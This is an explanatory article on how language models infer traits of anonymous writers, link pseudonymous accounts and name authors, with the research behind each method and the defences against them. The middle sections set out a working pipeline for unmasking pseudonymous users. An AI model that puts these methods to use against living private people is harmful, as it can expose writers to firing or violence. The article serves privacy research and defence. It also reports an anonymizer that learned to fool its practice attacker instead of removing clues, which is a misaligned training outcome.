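# How AI identifies anonymous writers, and what that means for anonymous speech

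## How a text can reveal who wrote it

Authorship analysis is the study of what a text reveals about its writer. Scholars first applied it to disputed plays, letters and pamphlets, and forensic linguists later used it on ransom notes and threats. Most recently, researchers have applied it to writing that people post online without a name or under an invented one, such as a username. Deanonymization means connecting such a text or account to a real person. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of the work that once required an expert.

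In the United States, the First Amendment protects anonymous speech. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted in *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) that courts have generally upheld the right to anonymity when someone has tried to force a company to name an anonymous user.

### Three tasks

Suppose someone posts this on a local news forum under a username: "Third night on the ward in a row and the tram was late again.. they wont fix the rota whilst the new wing sits empty."

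Attribute inference means working out facts about the writer that the text does not state, without identifying the writer by name. "Ward" and "rota" suggest a hospital job in Britain, and the tram narrows the location to the few British cities with trams.

Account linking means finding that two accounts belong to the same person. An anonymous hospital worker and a cyclist on another forum might both drop the apostrophe from "wont", end sentences with two full stops and complain about the same tram. One person probably runs both accounts, and if the cyclist posts under a real name, the link identifies the hospital worker. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) lists some uses of linking by style: finding clusters of sockpuppets (accounts one person runs while posing as several people) and connecting accounts on dark-web forums to accounts on the ordinary web.

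Authorship attribution means identifying who wrote a text. The hospital's managers might have emails from forty nurses and compare the post with each nurse's writing. Those forty possible authors are the candidate pool. *Authorship Attribution*, by Koppel, Schler and Argamon, describes the simplest version of the problem, which is also the version researchers have studied most. It has a small, closed set of candidates, plenty of writing by each, and an anonymous text of reasonable length. The hospital post doesn't meet the last condition because it is only twenty-five words long.

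In practice, each task helps with the others. An investigator who has inferred that the writer is a hospital worker in a city with trams has greatly narrowed the list of candidates before comparing any writing styles.

### Style and content

The hospital post contains clues in its style ("whilst" instead of "while", the missing apostrophe, the doubled full stop) and in its content (the ward, the tram, the complaint about management). Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, concentrates on the style clues, especially function words (articles, prepositions, conjunctions and other small words that carry grammar more than meaning). A nurse who switches from writing about hospital rotas to writing about bicycle gears will change most of the nouns but still use "of" and "the" about as often.

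In *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text*, Argamon, Koppel and colleagues measured how well each kind of clue works for attribute inference. They used classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones. They trained them to infer gender and age from the blogs of 19,320 people, native language from English essays by 1,290 university students from five countries, and neuroticism (roughly, a tendency to worry) from 198 essays by psychology students. The table gives the percentage of writers the classifiers sorted correctly.

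| Trait | Baseline | Style only | Content only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | 50.0 | 72.0 | 75.1 | 76.1 |
| Age (3 groups) | 42.7 | 66.9 | 75.5 | 77.7 |
| Native language (5 groups) | 20.0 | 65.1 | 82.3 | 79.3 |
| Neuroticism (2 groups) | 50.0 | 65.7 | 53.0 | 63.1 |

Content clues appear stronger for three of the four traits, but there is reason to doubt the figure for native language. The students wrote on set topics, and teachers in different countries may have given different instructions. The words that best marked out the Spanish group included "restoration", "comedy" and "hardcastle", which seem to reflect what the students were reading more than their native language. Argamon and colleagues attribute the differences in content to the design of the experiment. Content clues always carry this risk, because they can raise accuracy in an experiment and then fail on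 other texts.

The line between style and content is also unclear. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the two can be separated at all. It cites Mikros and Argiri, who tested several measures that are topic-neutral in theory and found that many of them correlated with topic.

### Counting words: the Federalist Papers

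Classical stylometry has three steps. The analyst first chooses features, such as the words "upon" and "by" or the number of commas, and counts them in each text. The analyst then divides each count by the length of the text. The resulting list of rates, or vector, x = (x₁, x₂, … xₙ), is the text's profile. Finally, the analyst compares the profile of the unknown text with those of known authors. In one common method, the computer learns a set of weights, w₁ to wₙ, from each candidate's known writing, with higher weights for features typical of that candidate. It then uses the unknown text's rates to calculate w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ for each candidate and picks the one with the highest total.

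The founding modern example is the Federalist Papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the Constitution. Historians disagreed about whether Hamilton or Madison had written twelve of them. Mosteller and Wallace gave a statistical answer in *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (1963) and a full account in their book *Inference and Disputed Authorship* (1964).

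Sentence length could not distinguish Hamilton from Madison, since Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59. Mosteller and Wallace also distrusted words such as "war", which they called "contextual", because their rate depends on the subject of the essay. Small words such as "upon" did distinguish the two men. Hamilton used "upon" about three times in every thousand words, and Madison about once in six thousand.

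To combine many such words, they turned rates into odds. Their own illustration takes the word "also" and supposes that Hamilton used it 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times. A 2,000-word essay should then contain 0.5 uses if Hamilton wrote it and 1 use if Madison did. A standard formula for rare events, the Poisson distribution, gives the probability of seeing exactly x uses when one expects λ of them:

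P(x) = e^(−λ) λ^x / x!

If the word appears four times in the essay, the formula gives a probability of 0.00158 for Hamilton and 0.0153 for Madison, a ratio of about 10 to 1 in Madison's favour. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, multiplies the starting odds by this ratio. A historian who began at 999 to 1 for Hamilton should therefore come down to about 100 to 1. Each further word multiplies the odds again, provided that the words vary independently.

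Mosteller and Wallace began with 165 words and kept 30. They estimated how often each man used them from about 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison. For their main results, they preferred a more cautious formula than the Poisson, one that lets a writer's rate vary from essay to essay so that a single odd word can't decide the result. They attributed all twelve disputed papers to Madison. The weakest case was No. 55, at 80 to 1 after they had reduced the odds to account for known flaws in the method, and the next weakest was 800 to 1. For other papers the raw odds ran into the millions, but Mosteller and Wallace did not take these literally, because no formula accounts for the chance that one man heavily revised the other's draft or that somebody miscounted.

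Mosteller and Wallace based their finding on style alone. Their conditions were very favourable, since they had two candidates and a great deal of known text by each. They left it to others to pick one author from among many candidates.

### One hundred thousand blogs

For decades, most authorship research worked with a few hundred candidates at most. *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) raised the number to 100,000. Singling out one person among that many takes about 17 bits of information, where each bit halves the pool of candidates. The proportion in which a person uses two near-synonyms, such as "since" and "because", typically provides less than one bit, so the method needs many markers at once.

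The researchers reduced each blog post to about 1,200 numbers, such as the frequency of words in capitals, the number of words that occur only once, and measures of sentence grammar. To keep topic out, the only individual words they counted were function words, such as "the" and "of". They also removed signatures and markup. Then they took three posts out of a blog, treated them as anonymous, and had the computer rank all 100,000 blogs as possible sources. The top guess was right in about 20% of cases, compared with one in 100,000 for random guessing. The right blog was among the top twenty in 35% of cases. When the computer had 40 to 50 known posts by the author to learn from, instead of the average 20, the top guess was right in 30 to 35% of cases.

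A system that always guesses will often name the wrong person. To reduce these errors, it can abstain when its confidence falls below a set threshold. Precision is the share of its guesses that are right. Recall is the share of anonymous authors in the pool whom it correctly identifies. Raising the threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall. Narayanan and colleagues raised precision from 20% to over 80% while only halving recall. For every 100 anonymous authors, that means about ten correct names, two or three wrong ones and no answer for the rest.

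Those figures come from posts and blogs that shared a setting. An anonymous political writer may have published nothing under a real name except a cooking blog. To test cases like this, the team found about 2,000 pairs of blogs whose owners had listed both on one Google profile, then used one blog in each pair to search for the other. Accuracy fell to about 12%. When the system could decline to guess, precision rose above 50% but recall again halved, so it identified about six in every hundred authors correctly and nearly as many incorrectly. Yadav and Jiang (2026), in *Consistent yet Contextual*, offer a reason for such drops. They find that one person has several consistent styles, and that audience, genre and the preceding conversation affect how recognisable a piece of writing is.

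Researchers have largely replaced the hand-picked features used in the Federalist and blog studies with neural networks that learn their own features from examples. These networks score better, but they have brought back the old problem of topic. According to *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026), they are prone to tie an author's identity to a subject rather than a style.

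### False matches in a large pool

Identifying a writer gets harder as the number of candidates grows, whatever the clues. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) searched among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. If a matcher compared an anonymous account with each of those users and wrongly accepted only 1 innocent candidate in 10,000, it would still accept about nine people who had nothing to do with the account. Even if it also accepted the true author, its precision, the share of its matches that are right, would be only about 10%.

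The same matcher would work very well in a small pool. Among fifty suspects, it would produce a false match once in 200 searches, and more than 99% of its matches would be correct. For 90% of its matches to be correct among 89,000 candidates, it could accept only about 1 wrong candidate in 800,000. This is called a base-rate effect. When true matches are very rare among the comparisons, even a tiny error rate yields more false matches than true ones.

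There is a second base rate, which experiments often fix at its most convenient value. The true author may not be in the pool at all. Narayanan and colleagues always tested with the right blog present, and an investigator in the real world has no such assurance. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect. Let p be the share of searches in which the author is in the pool, R the recall, W the share of those searches that end in a wrong name, and F the share of the remaining searches, where no right answer exists, that end in any name. Then

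Precision = pR / (pR + pW + (1 − p)F)

Suppose a system names the right author in 50% of searches where the author is in the pool of candidates, and names a wrong person in 5% of searches whether or not the author is in the pool. If the author is always in the pool, the system's precision, the share of its identifications that are correct, is 91%. Precision falls to 50% if the author is in the pool in one search out of ten, and to 9% if the author is there in one out of a hundred.

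### Practical obscurity

A list of ten possible authors, only one of them correct, can still help a patient investigator, who can narrow it with other evidence. *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* gives two examples of such evidence. One is location, since whoever wrote the once-anonymous blog Washingtonienne almost certainly lived in or near Washington, D.C. The other is login times, which police could demand from a blog host and compare with the times of the anonymous posts. But each check takes time, and few people matter enough to a stranger to justify hours of work.

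Practical obscurity is protection that exists only because identifying someone takes too much effort. The phrase comes from a dispute over an FBI criminal record. In that case, the US Supreme Court accepted that information could be publicly available elsewhere and still be "practically obscure", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Lermen and colleagues apply the idea to pseudonyms. Automated attacks had existed for years. A well-known one matched anonymous Netflix film ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, but it needed structured data, meaning information already laid out in comparable fields, such as a film, a score and a date. Forum posts are loose prose, so someone had to read them, notice the tram and the ward, and search for the writer.

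Most people with a pseudonym were protected mainly by the labour it took to identify them. Lermen and colleagues argue that language models remove this protection mainly by reducing that labour, since the clues the models pick up are ones a skilled investigator would also have recognised.

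## Experiments on inferring traits, linking accounts and naming authors

Researchers need to know the right answers to measure how often a system identifies people correctly, but truly anonymous writers do not supply them. Some teams have asked human readers to work out the answers, some have used accounts that their owners had publicly linked, and one had access to a conference's confidential records.

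### Inferring traits from Reddit comments

Someone who complains online about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn" has probably revealed their city, because drivers make this manoeuvre mainly in Melbourne. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, inferred Melbourne from one such comment about a commute. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) wrote the comment for *Beyond Memorization* to resemble the real ones they studied.

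The team collected 5,814 comments by 520 users of Reddit, a site divided into topic forums called subreddits. They had no verified facts about these people, so they read the comments themselves and recorded what they could work out about eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They also scored how certain they felt about each label. They could see which subreddit a comment came from and could search the web in the hardest cases, while the models received only the text.

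The team then tested the models on the 1,066 labels that the readers were at least quite certain about. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). For location, it had to produce a place name instead of choosing from a list, and it matched 86.2% of the labels. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models took 1/100 of the money and 1/240 of the time that human readers needed.

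The 85.5% measures agreement with careful readers, who may be wrong. If a reader and GPT-4 both assumed that a user who wrote about make-up was a woman, the experiment counted the guess as correct even if the user was a man. The figure covers only the traits that a human could infer. Eight traits for 520 people make 4,160 possible labels, and the team scored the models on about a quarter of them. How often a model would invent an answer for the rest is unknown.

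Most of the clues came from what people wrote about, such as the hook turn, though regional slang also helped. Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that steers a friendly conversation towards personal details. Over 224 conversations, it inferred location, age and sex correctly 59% of the time. But GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the user, so the result is weak evidence of how real people would respond.

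GPT-4 is now several generations old. In 2025, Du and colleagues described a newer system, AutoProfiler, that divides the work among four cooperating AI agents. Lermen and colleagues cite its accuracy as 85 to 92%. This is slightly higher than GPT-4's figure, but the two are not comparable because the teams used different data.

### Linking accounts

A list of traits identifies someone only when an investigator can match it to a person. Lermen and colleagues built a system that does this matching in four steps, which they call extract, search, reason and calibrate. In their main experiment, the system started from a LinkedIn profile and looked for the same person's Hacker News account.

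In the extract step, a language model reads everything a Hacker News user has posted and writes a short biography. Another summary covers the jobs and schools on the LinkedIn page. In the search step, the system turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It can compare these lists very quickly, and it picks out the 100 Hacker News users closest to the LinkedIn profile. In the reason step, a cheap language model reads those 100 summaries and chooses the most likely match, or none. A stronger model then examines the chosen pair in detail and gives a confidence score. The calibrate step sets the minimum score needed for the system to give an answer.

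The team knew the right answers because they chose people who had put their LinkedIn address in their Hacker News biography. They deleted the addresses, names and other direct identifiers, then tested whether the system could still match the accounts. It had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles against a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News users.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
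|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four steps | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The older method adapts the attack on Netflix ratings, reducing each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as employers and programming languages. The original attack was designed for film ratings, so the 0.1% result is easy to beat. The middle row is a fairer comparison, and it shows how much the reasoning step contributes when mistakes must be rare. The search usually ranks the right account near the top, but it is poor at telling it from similar ones.

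Results were much weaker when the system had less information. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted both in the largest film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. They treated each user's posts in the two places as if they came from two people, and kept only the films mentioned, the user's apparent rating of each and the dates. At 99% precision, the system matched only 2.8% of users. Nearly half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, recall rose from 3.1% for users with one film in common to 48.1% for those with ten or more.

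A third experiment split Reddit users' histories into two halves, a year apart, and kept the full range of subjects. With 10,000 candidates, the system matched the halves for about a third of the users at 99% precision. All these results depend mainly on what people say about themselves and their interests, and little on how they write.

The Hacker News figures probably overstate the danger to a careful person, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. People who link their accounts publicly have no reason to keep other details out of their posts, and those details remain after their names are deleted. A nurse who feared being sacked might never mention the ward, or might change a few facts. Splitting one account in two does not depend on people who link their accounts publicly, but the user still had no reason to behave differently in the two halves.

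Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong matches should still hold in real cases, since a system should be no more likely to guess wrongly about a careful user than about a careless one. Even if they are right, precision would fall, because the system would find fewer correct matches among careful users.

The researchers estimated that even if only one search in 10,000 had a right answer in the pool, a version of the system could still find about 9% of the findable people at 90% precision. This estimate needs particular caution because it requires the system to wrongly name someone in only about one in a million of the searches with no right answer. The experiment included 5,000 such searches, far too few to measure an error rate that low.

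### Searching the open web

The team also tried a simpler attack with no fixed candidate pool. They gave an AI agent, a model that can carry out a task in many steps, a description of a Hacker News user with direct identifiers removed. The agent searched the web for the person. It correctly named 226 of 338 users and gave the wrong name for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. These users had also linked their own LinkedIn pages, so the same bias applies.

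Only one test involved people whose names somebody had deliberately withheld. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI, after removing some identifying details. A researcher named Li ran an agent on 24 of the transcripts and matched six scientists to their published papers. Lermen and colleagues then ran their own agent on the transcripts of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent proposed eleven names, and the team judged nine of them correct. For the other two, the transcript contradicted the named person's academic record.

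They describe this as 50% more matches than Li found, but they also tried more transcripts, and their success rate was 27% compared with Li's 25%. Neither team had a list of the scientists' real identities. Both teams checked by hand whether each proposed scientist fitted the transcript, so they would have counted a wrong person who happened to fit as a success. Still, the agent needed only a description of a research project, and if the project is unusual, that description may fit only one person.

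### Naming the author of one text

An even simpler method is to show a model one text and ask who wrote it. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) did this without giving the model web access, a list of candidates or any other writing samples, so the answer had to come from what it had learned in training.

A model may have seen a text in training with the author's name attached, so the team used texts that had never been public or had appeared only recently. The largest set was 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which keeps its reviewers' names secret. One member of the team, Hal Daumé III, had been a programme co-chair of the conference and had the records. He ran these tests alone and did not share the reviews with his colleagues.

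Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 22%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download, did so for 5%.

The answer key is excellent, but the reviewers are unusual in that they are all researchers in a single field, and most such researchers have published papers. The model had no list of candidates, but the text was recognizably a machine-learning review, which narrows the choice from everyone alive to several thousand people.

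In a broader test on Reddit, the team collected 1,258 recent comments of at least 200 words, mostly from subreddits about science, programming and other technical subjects. Fable 5.2 gave the exact username for 31% of the comments. Accuracy depended heavily on how much the user had posted in the same subreddit over twelve months.

| Posts and comments in that subreddit | Comments tested | Correct username |
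|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 2% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% |

Active users also supplied more of the comments, which raises the overall figure. Of the 860 users, 26% had at least one comment that Fable 5.2 recognised. The people most directly at risk are those who post something sensitive from a throwaway account while running a busy main account. The main account's username is often a pseudonym too, so anyone who wanted their real name would still have to find out who owned that account.

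Fable 5.2 also named authors more often when the text was longer. Among recently published short stories and novel excerpts, it named the author of 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

### Familiarity and confidence

Desai and colleagues found a simple way to predict who is at risk of being identified. They gave each model a person's name or username, without any text, and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. On Reddit, the ratings from a slightly older model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted its success better than the user's level of activity did. This is probably because the models recognise people whose writing appeared often in their training data, but outsiders cannot inspect that data, so the evidence is indirect.

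A low familiarity rating gives an account less protection when the model uses more computation to reason before it answers. For Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. For unfamiliar accounts, it rose from zero to 8%.

The models also gave confidence levels for their answers, which matters because a tool that is right 31% of the time is of little use unless people can tell which answers to believe. The team checked these confidence levels on the recent public texts, which included stories, research papers, journal reviews and Reddit comments but not the ICML reviews. Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those answers were right. For every 100 texts, that means about 22 correct names and three wrong ones. A cautious user would ignore the other 75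 answers and miss only about five correct names.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was less reliable. It gave a confidence of 25% or more for most of its answers, and only 7% of those were right. Fable 5.2's 87% would fall in a sample with fewer writers it could recognise.

The journalist Kelsey Piper has reported that an AI model recognised her from her unsigned writing. A single case can't show how often such guesses succeed, but hers fits the pattern that writers are easier to identify when they have published a lot under their own names, as Piper has.

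### How much of this is style?

A model might identify a research paper's author from the prose or from information about who works on the subject. Desai and colleagues tried to separate the two with 34 recent papers on language technology. They first gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords for each paper and asked for two researchers who worked on that problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, the figure rose to 53%. When they supplied the full text and asked who wrote it, Opus 5.5 named an author 76% of the time.

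So a paragraph about the subject was enough for most of the successes. The further gain of 23 percentage points amounts to eight papers, and it can't all be attributed to style, because the full text also describes methods and data and cites earlier work, often by the same authors.

Journal reviews give stronger evidence that models use more than a text's subject to identify its writer. Opus 5.5 correctly guessed the reviewer 2% of the time when given only the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time when given the review. But reviews have content of their own, including the reviewer's favourite objections and recommended reading. Of 1,559 public reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 80% of these and 17% of the others.

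The models' explanations mention clues from both content and style. For one review, Fable 5.2 cited the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist's view of how economic growth affects wellbeing, and British spelling. Such explanations suggest that a model combines whatever clues are available, though they don't prove how it reached its answer.

Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models an easier task. Given a paper's title and abstract, each model chose which of five named researchers was an author, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, chose correctly 69% of the time when the other four researchers came from a random mix of fields, but only 42% when those researchers worked on similar topics. Much of the higher figure is evidently explained by knowledge of who works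 on what.

Gloire and Mitra say that their design excludes style, and they attribute the remaining success to how researchers frame problems. But an abstract is prose, so style may have contributed. Their comparison with humans is also hard to interpret. Twenty graduate researchers chose correctly only 11% of the time, which is worse than random guessing, perhaps because the wrong names were often better known than the right one. Chance is therefore a better baseline for judging the model's ability than these readers are.

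When Gloire and Mitra let their models name authors freely, the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. By September 2026, Opus 5.5 could name authors this way, and less than two months later Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as high on Reddit comments. An experiment in which a model fails to name authors may therefore go out of date quickly.

### Who is exposed to which method

In both the account-linking and single-text experiments, people who had written more in public were generally easier to identify. Linking accounts requires a second profile to compare with the anonymous one, but a LinkedIn page listing a few jobs may be enough. Naming an author from a single text requires a model already trained on the person's writing.

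A linking system might find the name of the hospital worker who complained about the rota if the worker had posted under the same username for years and also had a LinkedIn page. Asking a model who wrote the post would probably fail, because it is only twenty-five words long and the worker has published little. A well-known columnist who publishes one long anonymous essay leaves no posting history to link, but a model may recognise the author from the essay itself.

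## Defences and how well they work

The hospital worker's post about the rota contained clues in both its style and its content. If a defence removes only one kind, an investigator can still use the other.

### Disguising style by hand

Style obfuscation means rewriting a text to remove its author's writing habits while keeping its meaning. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary paraphrasing, which may leave the author's style intact, and from style transfer, which usually rewrites a text in a chosen style.

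For *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012), Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt asked people with no training in stylometry to hide their own style in one passage and imitate another author's in a second. When people hid their style, the attribution programs of the time did little better than random guessing. But those programs mostly analysed style, and nobody had designed them to handle deliberate disguise. Disguising one's writing is also slow. A writer can easily swap words, but habits of grammar are harder to notice and change, especially over a long text.

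### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can do the same job in seconds. Desai and colleagues told Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, to rewrite texts so that the author's style was harder to identify but the content stayed the same. They made two rewrites of each text and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name the author of every version. The table shows the share of authors it named correctly, averaged over the two rewrites.

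| Type of text | Texts | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 398 | 41.2% | 15.6% |
| Reddit comments | 1,236 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Public journal reviews | 672 | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Stories | 199 | 20.1% | 16.4% |
| Research papers | 118 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

The large drop for private reviews is based on only six people, who contributed anonymous reviews they had written for conferences, so it may not hold for other reviewers. Rewriting made almost no difference for papers.

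This is because a model told to keep the content also keeps the clues in it. A model might turn the hospital post into this: "This is my third consecutive night on the ward, and the tram was late again. Management will not fix the rota while the new wing remains empty." The rewrite removes the doubled full stop, the missing apostrophe and "whilst", but keeps the ward, the tram, the rota and the empty wing. A rewritten research paper likewise has the same methods, data and citations as the original, and Opus 5.5 could often name an author from a title and abstract alone. Style probably matters more in reviews, because a reviewer writes about somebody else's work.

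Rewriting also did little to protect the best-known writers. Opus 5.5 rated the author as very familiar for 34 stories. It named the author from 32 of the originals and, on average, from 27.5 of the rewrites. This test did not include Claude Fable 5.2, which was better than Opus 5.5 at naming authors in every kind of text, so the figures probably overstate the protection against the strongest current model.

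Letting a model write more of the text may hide the author better. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, labelled 571 of the public journal reviews as human and 770 as AI-generated. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 45% of the reviews labelled human and 3.5% of those labelled AI-generated. This was not an experiment, so the gap may partly reflect that reviewers who relied on AI were less well known to begin with. The prompt also asked for a human author, which makes little sense for machine-written text. Still, if a model supplied both the opinions and the wording, the review would contain few clues to the person who submitted it.

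*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence of why rewriting hides style. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 research papers from before ChatGPT's release. The rewrites differed less from one another than the originals did. Across the team's datasets and models, the variance in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50%. The models are now old, and complexity is only one part of style, so the result doesn't show how many authors would escape identification.

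Sourati and colleagues found that when language models rewrote text, they kept the core content but strengthened patterns typical of dominant groups and weakened others. Someone who writes in a regional dialect may lose the features that readers would have recognised as theirs. This loss matters more in a poem than in an anonymous complaint about a rota.

### Removing revealing facts

To hide content clues, writers must first notice them, and most people are bad at this. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested 240 Americans on short invented posts, each of which revealed one trait, such as age or occupation. The participants did only slightly better than chance at saying which traits a model could infer. The researchers then told them the trait and asked them to rewrite the post to conceal it. They succeeded in 28% of cases, and ChatGPT did better on the same task. Paraphrasing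 was the most common strategy and the least effective. People did better when they replaced specific details with general ones or made the text more ambiguous.

Standard anonymizing tools search for names, places, dates and similar items and mask them. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) tested Microsoft's Azure tool on the comments of 426 Reddit users. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the users' known traits from the unedited comments and 66.3% from the masked ones. In the same team's earlier Reddit experiment, GPT-4 worked out users' locations about 55% of the time even after the tool removed every place name it detected.

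A tool that masks place names can miss other clues to a writer's location. In one comment, the writer mentions walking over to see the "left shark" live after final exams. The comment contains no place name, but the left shark was a dancer in the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl, which took place in Glendale, Arizona.

Staab and colleagues built an anonymizer with two roles. A guesser reads the text, infers the writer's traits and explains which words led to each guess. An editor uses those explanations to change the text. The guesser then tries again with only the new version, and the process repeats until the guesser fails or a fixed number of rounds is reached.

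The hospital post could go through two rounds like this:

- **Round one.** The guesser infers a hospital job from "ward" and "rota", and a British city with trams from "rota", "whilst" and "tram". The editor changes the post to: "Third night shift in a row and my ride in was late again.. they wont fix the schedule while the new building sits empty."
- **Round two.** The guesser can no longer name a country. It still infers shift work at a large site, perhaps a hospital or a warehouse, from "night shift" and "new building". The editor changes the post to: "Another long week and the trip in was slow again. They won't fix the schedule while there's space going unused."

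The edited post gives the guesser few clues. But readers of the local news forum no longer learn that a hospital's new wing is empty, which was the point of the post. Editing the post also doesn't hide the forum's name, which may reveal the area.

In the Reddit test, with GPT-4 as both guesser and editor, the share of traits inferred fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. An editor that worked for five rounds without the guesser's explanations protected people less than one that had them for two rounds.

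The method worked best on precise details. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city only 1.3% of the time, compared with 24.6% after Azure's masking, but it still named the right country 46% of the time. Hiding the city does more to protect an anonymous writer than hiding the country, because a city narrows the pool of candidates far more.

Staab and colleagues also asked 50 people to rate edited texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two-role method scored 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for preserving meaning, while Azure's masking scored 0.38 and 0.47. The two-role method's score for preserving meaning fell with each round, from 0.79 after one to 0.67 after three.

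GPT-4 both edited and attacked the text in these tests, so it may have missed the same clues both times. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) used a different and much newer attacker, GLM-5, on 723 invented comments. The paper's own anonymizer, also called GRASP, is a small model that does both the editing and the attacking. It can run on the writer's computer, so the writer doesn't have to send private text to a technology company.

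| Method | Traits inferred | Meaning kept (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 62.0% | 1.00 |
| Azure masking | 61.0% | 0.94 |
| Paraphrasing program | 53.8% | 0.85 |
| Guess and edit, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 0.61 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.42 |

Azure's masking was almost useless here. GRASP hid the most, but its most private setting lost more than half of the meaning, as scored by GLM-5 itself. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) reports that the original guess-and-edit method similarly tends to ruin texts when it runs on small local models. On 500 harder comments, where the clues were more often implicit, GLM-5 still inferred 33% of the traits after GRASP's strongest editing.

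In a failed version of GRASP, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh penalised the anonymizer only when its practice attacker guessed correctly. The anonymizer learned to keep a clue and reword it just enough to mislead that attacker, but GLM-5, a stronger model, still guessed correctly. They then got better results by penalising the anonymizer whenever the attacker made a confident guess, right or wrong, which pushed the anonymizer to delete the clue. A writer who checks a draft against one model faces the same problem, since a better model may be released while the post is still online.

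Both teams measured whether a model could infer traits. They did not test whether it could still link the edited accounts or name their owners. Removing facts should make linking harder, but how much harder is unknown.

### Refusals by model developers

Developers could train their models to refuse when someone asks who wrote an anonymous text, but models seldom refuse at present. Desai and colleagues sent most of their texts through an API, which lets software communicate with a model. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused more often than the other models they tested, but still for fewer than 2% of documents.

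The refusal rate varies greatly between products. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through the API, but for 323 of them in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Current models can therefore refuse often, and developers could raise the rate where it is low.

In a separate comparison on about 1,000 texts, the most common reason in Fable 5.2's refusals was the harm of naming the wrong person. Privacy appeared much less often. The first reason weakens as models improve and make fewer wrong identifications, even though a correct identification still harms the writer.

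Broad refusals to identify authors would also block legitimate work by historians studying disputed texts, forensic linguists examining threats, and forum moderators looking for sockpuppets. A writer might also want to check whether a model recognises a draft before posting it. If models refused to infer writers' traits as well, guess-and-edit anonymizers would stop working, because they need a model to guess those traits from the text.

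A narrower rule could let models guess at traits and at the identities of long-dead authors, but not name living private people. This would not hinder historians or anonymizers. It would still hinder moderators and writers checking their own drafts, because a model can't reliably tell who is asking. Some loss seems acceptable where a correct name could get someone fired or expose them to violence, since moderators and investigators usually have other evidence, such as login records. But each developer controls only its own models, so the protection would be uneven.

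### Limits set by platforms

Websites can make it harder to collect posts in bulk, for example by limiting how many pages one visitor may download or by restricting access to complete user histories. An investigator searching 89,000 forum users needs posts from all of them, so slowing the collection restores some practical obscurity. These limits do much less against someone who already has a suspect and needs to read only two accounts.

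Download limits also come too late to protect much of what people have already written. The Reddit comments that Staab and colleagues used were already in several large public collections, which a new limit would not affect.

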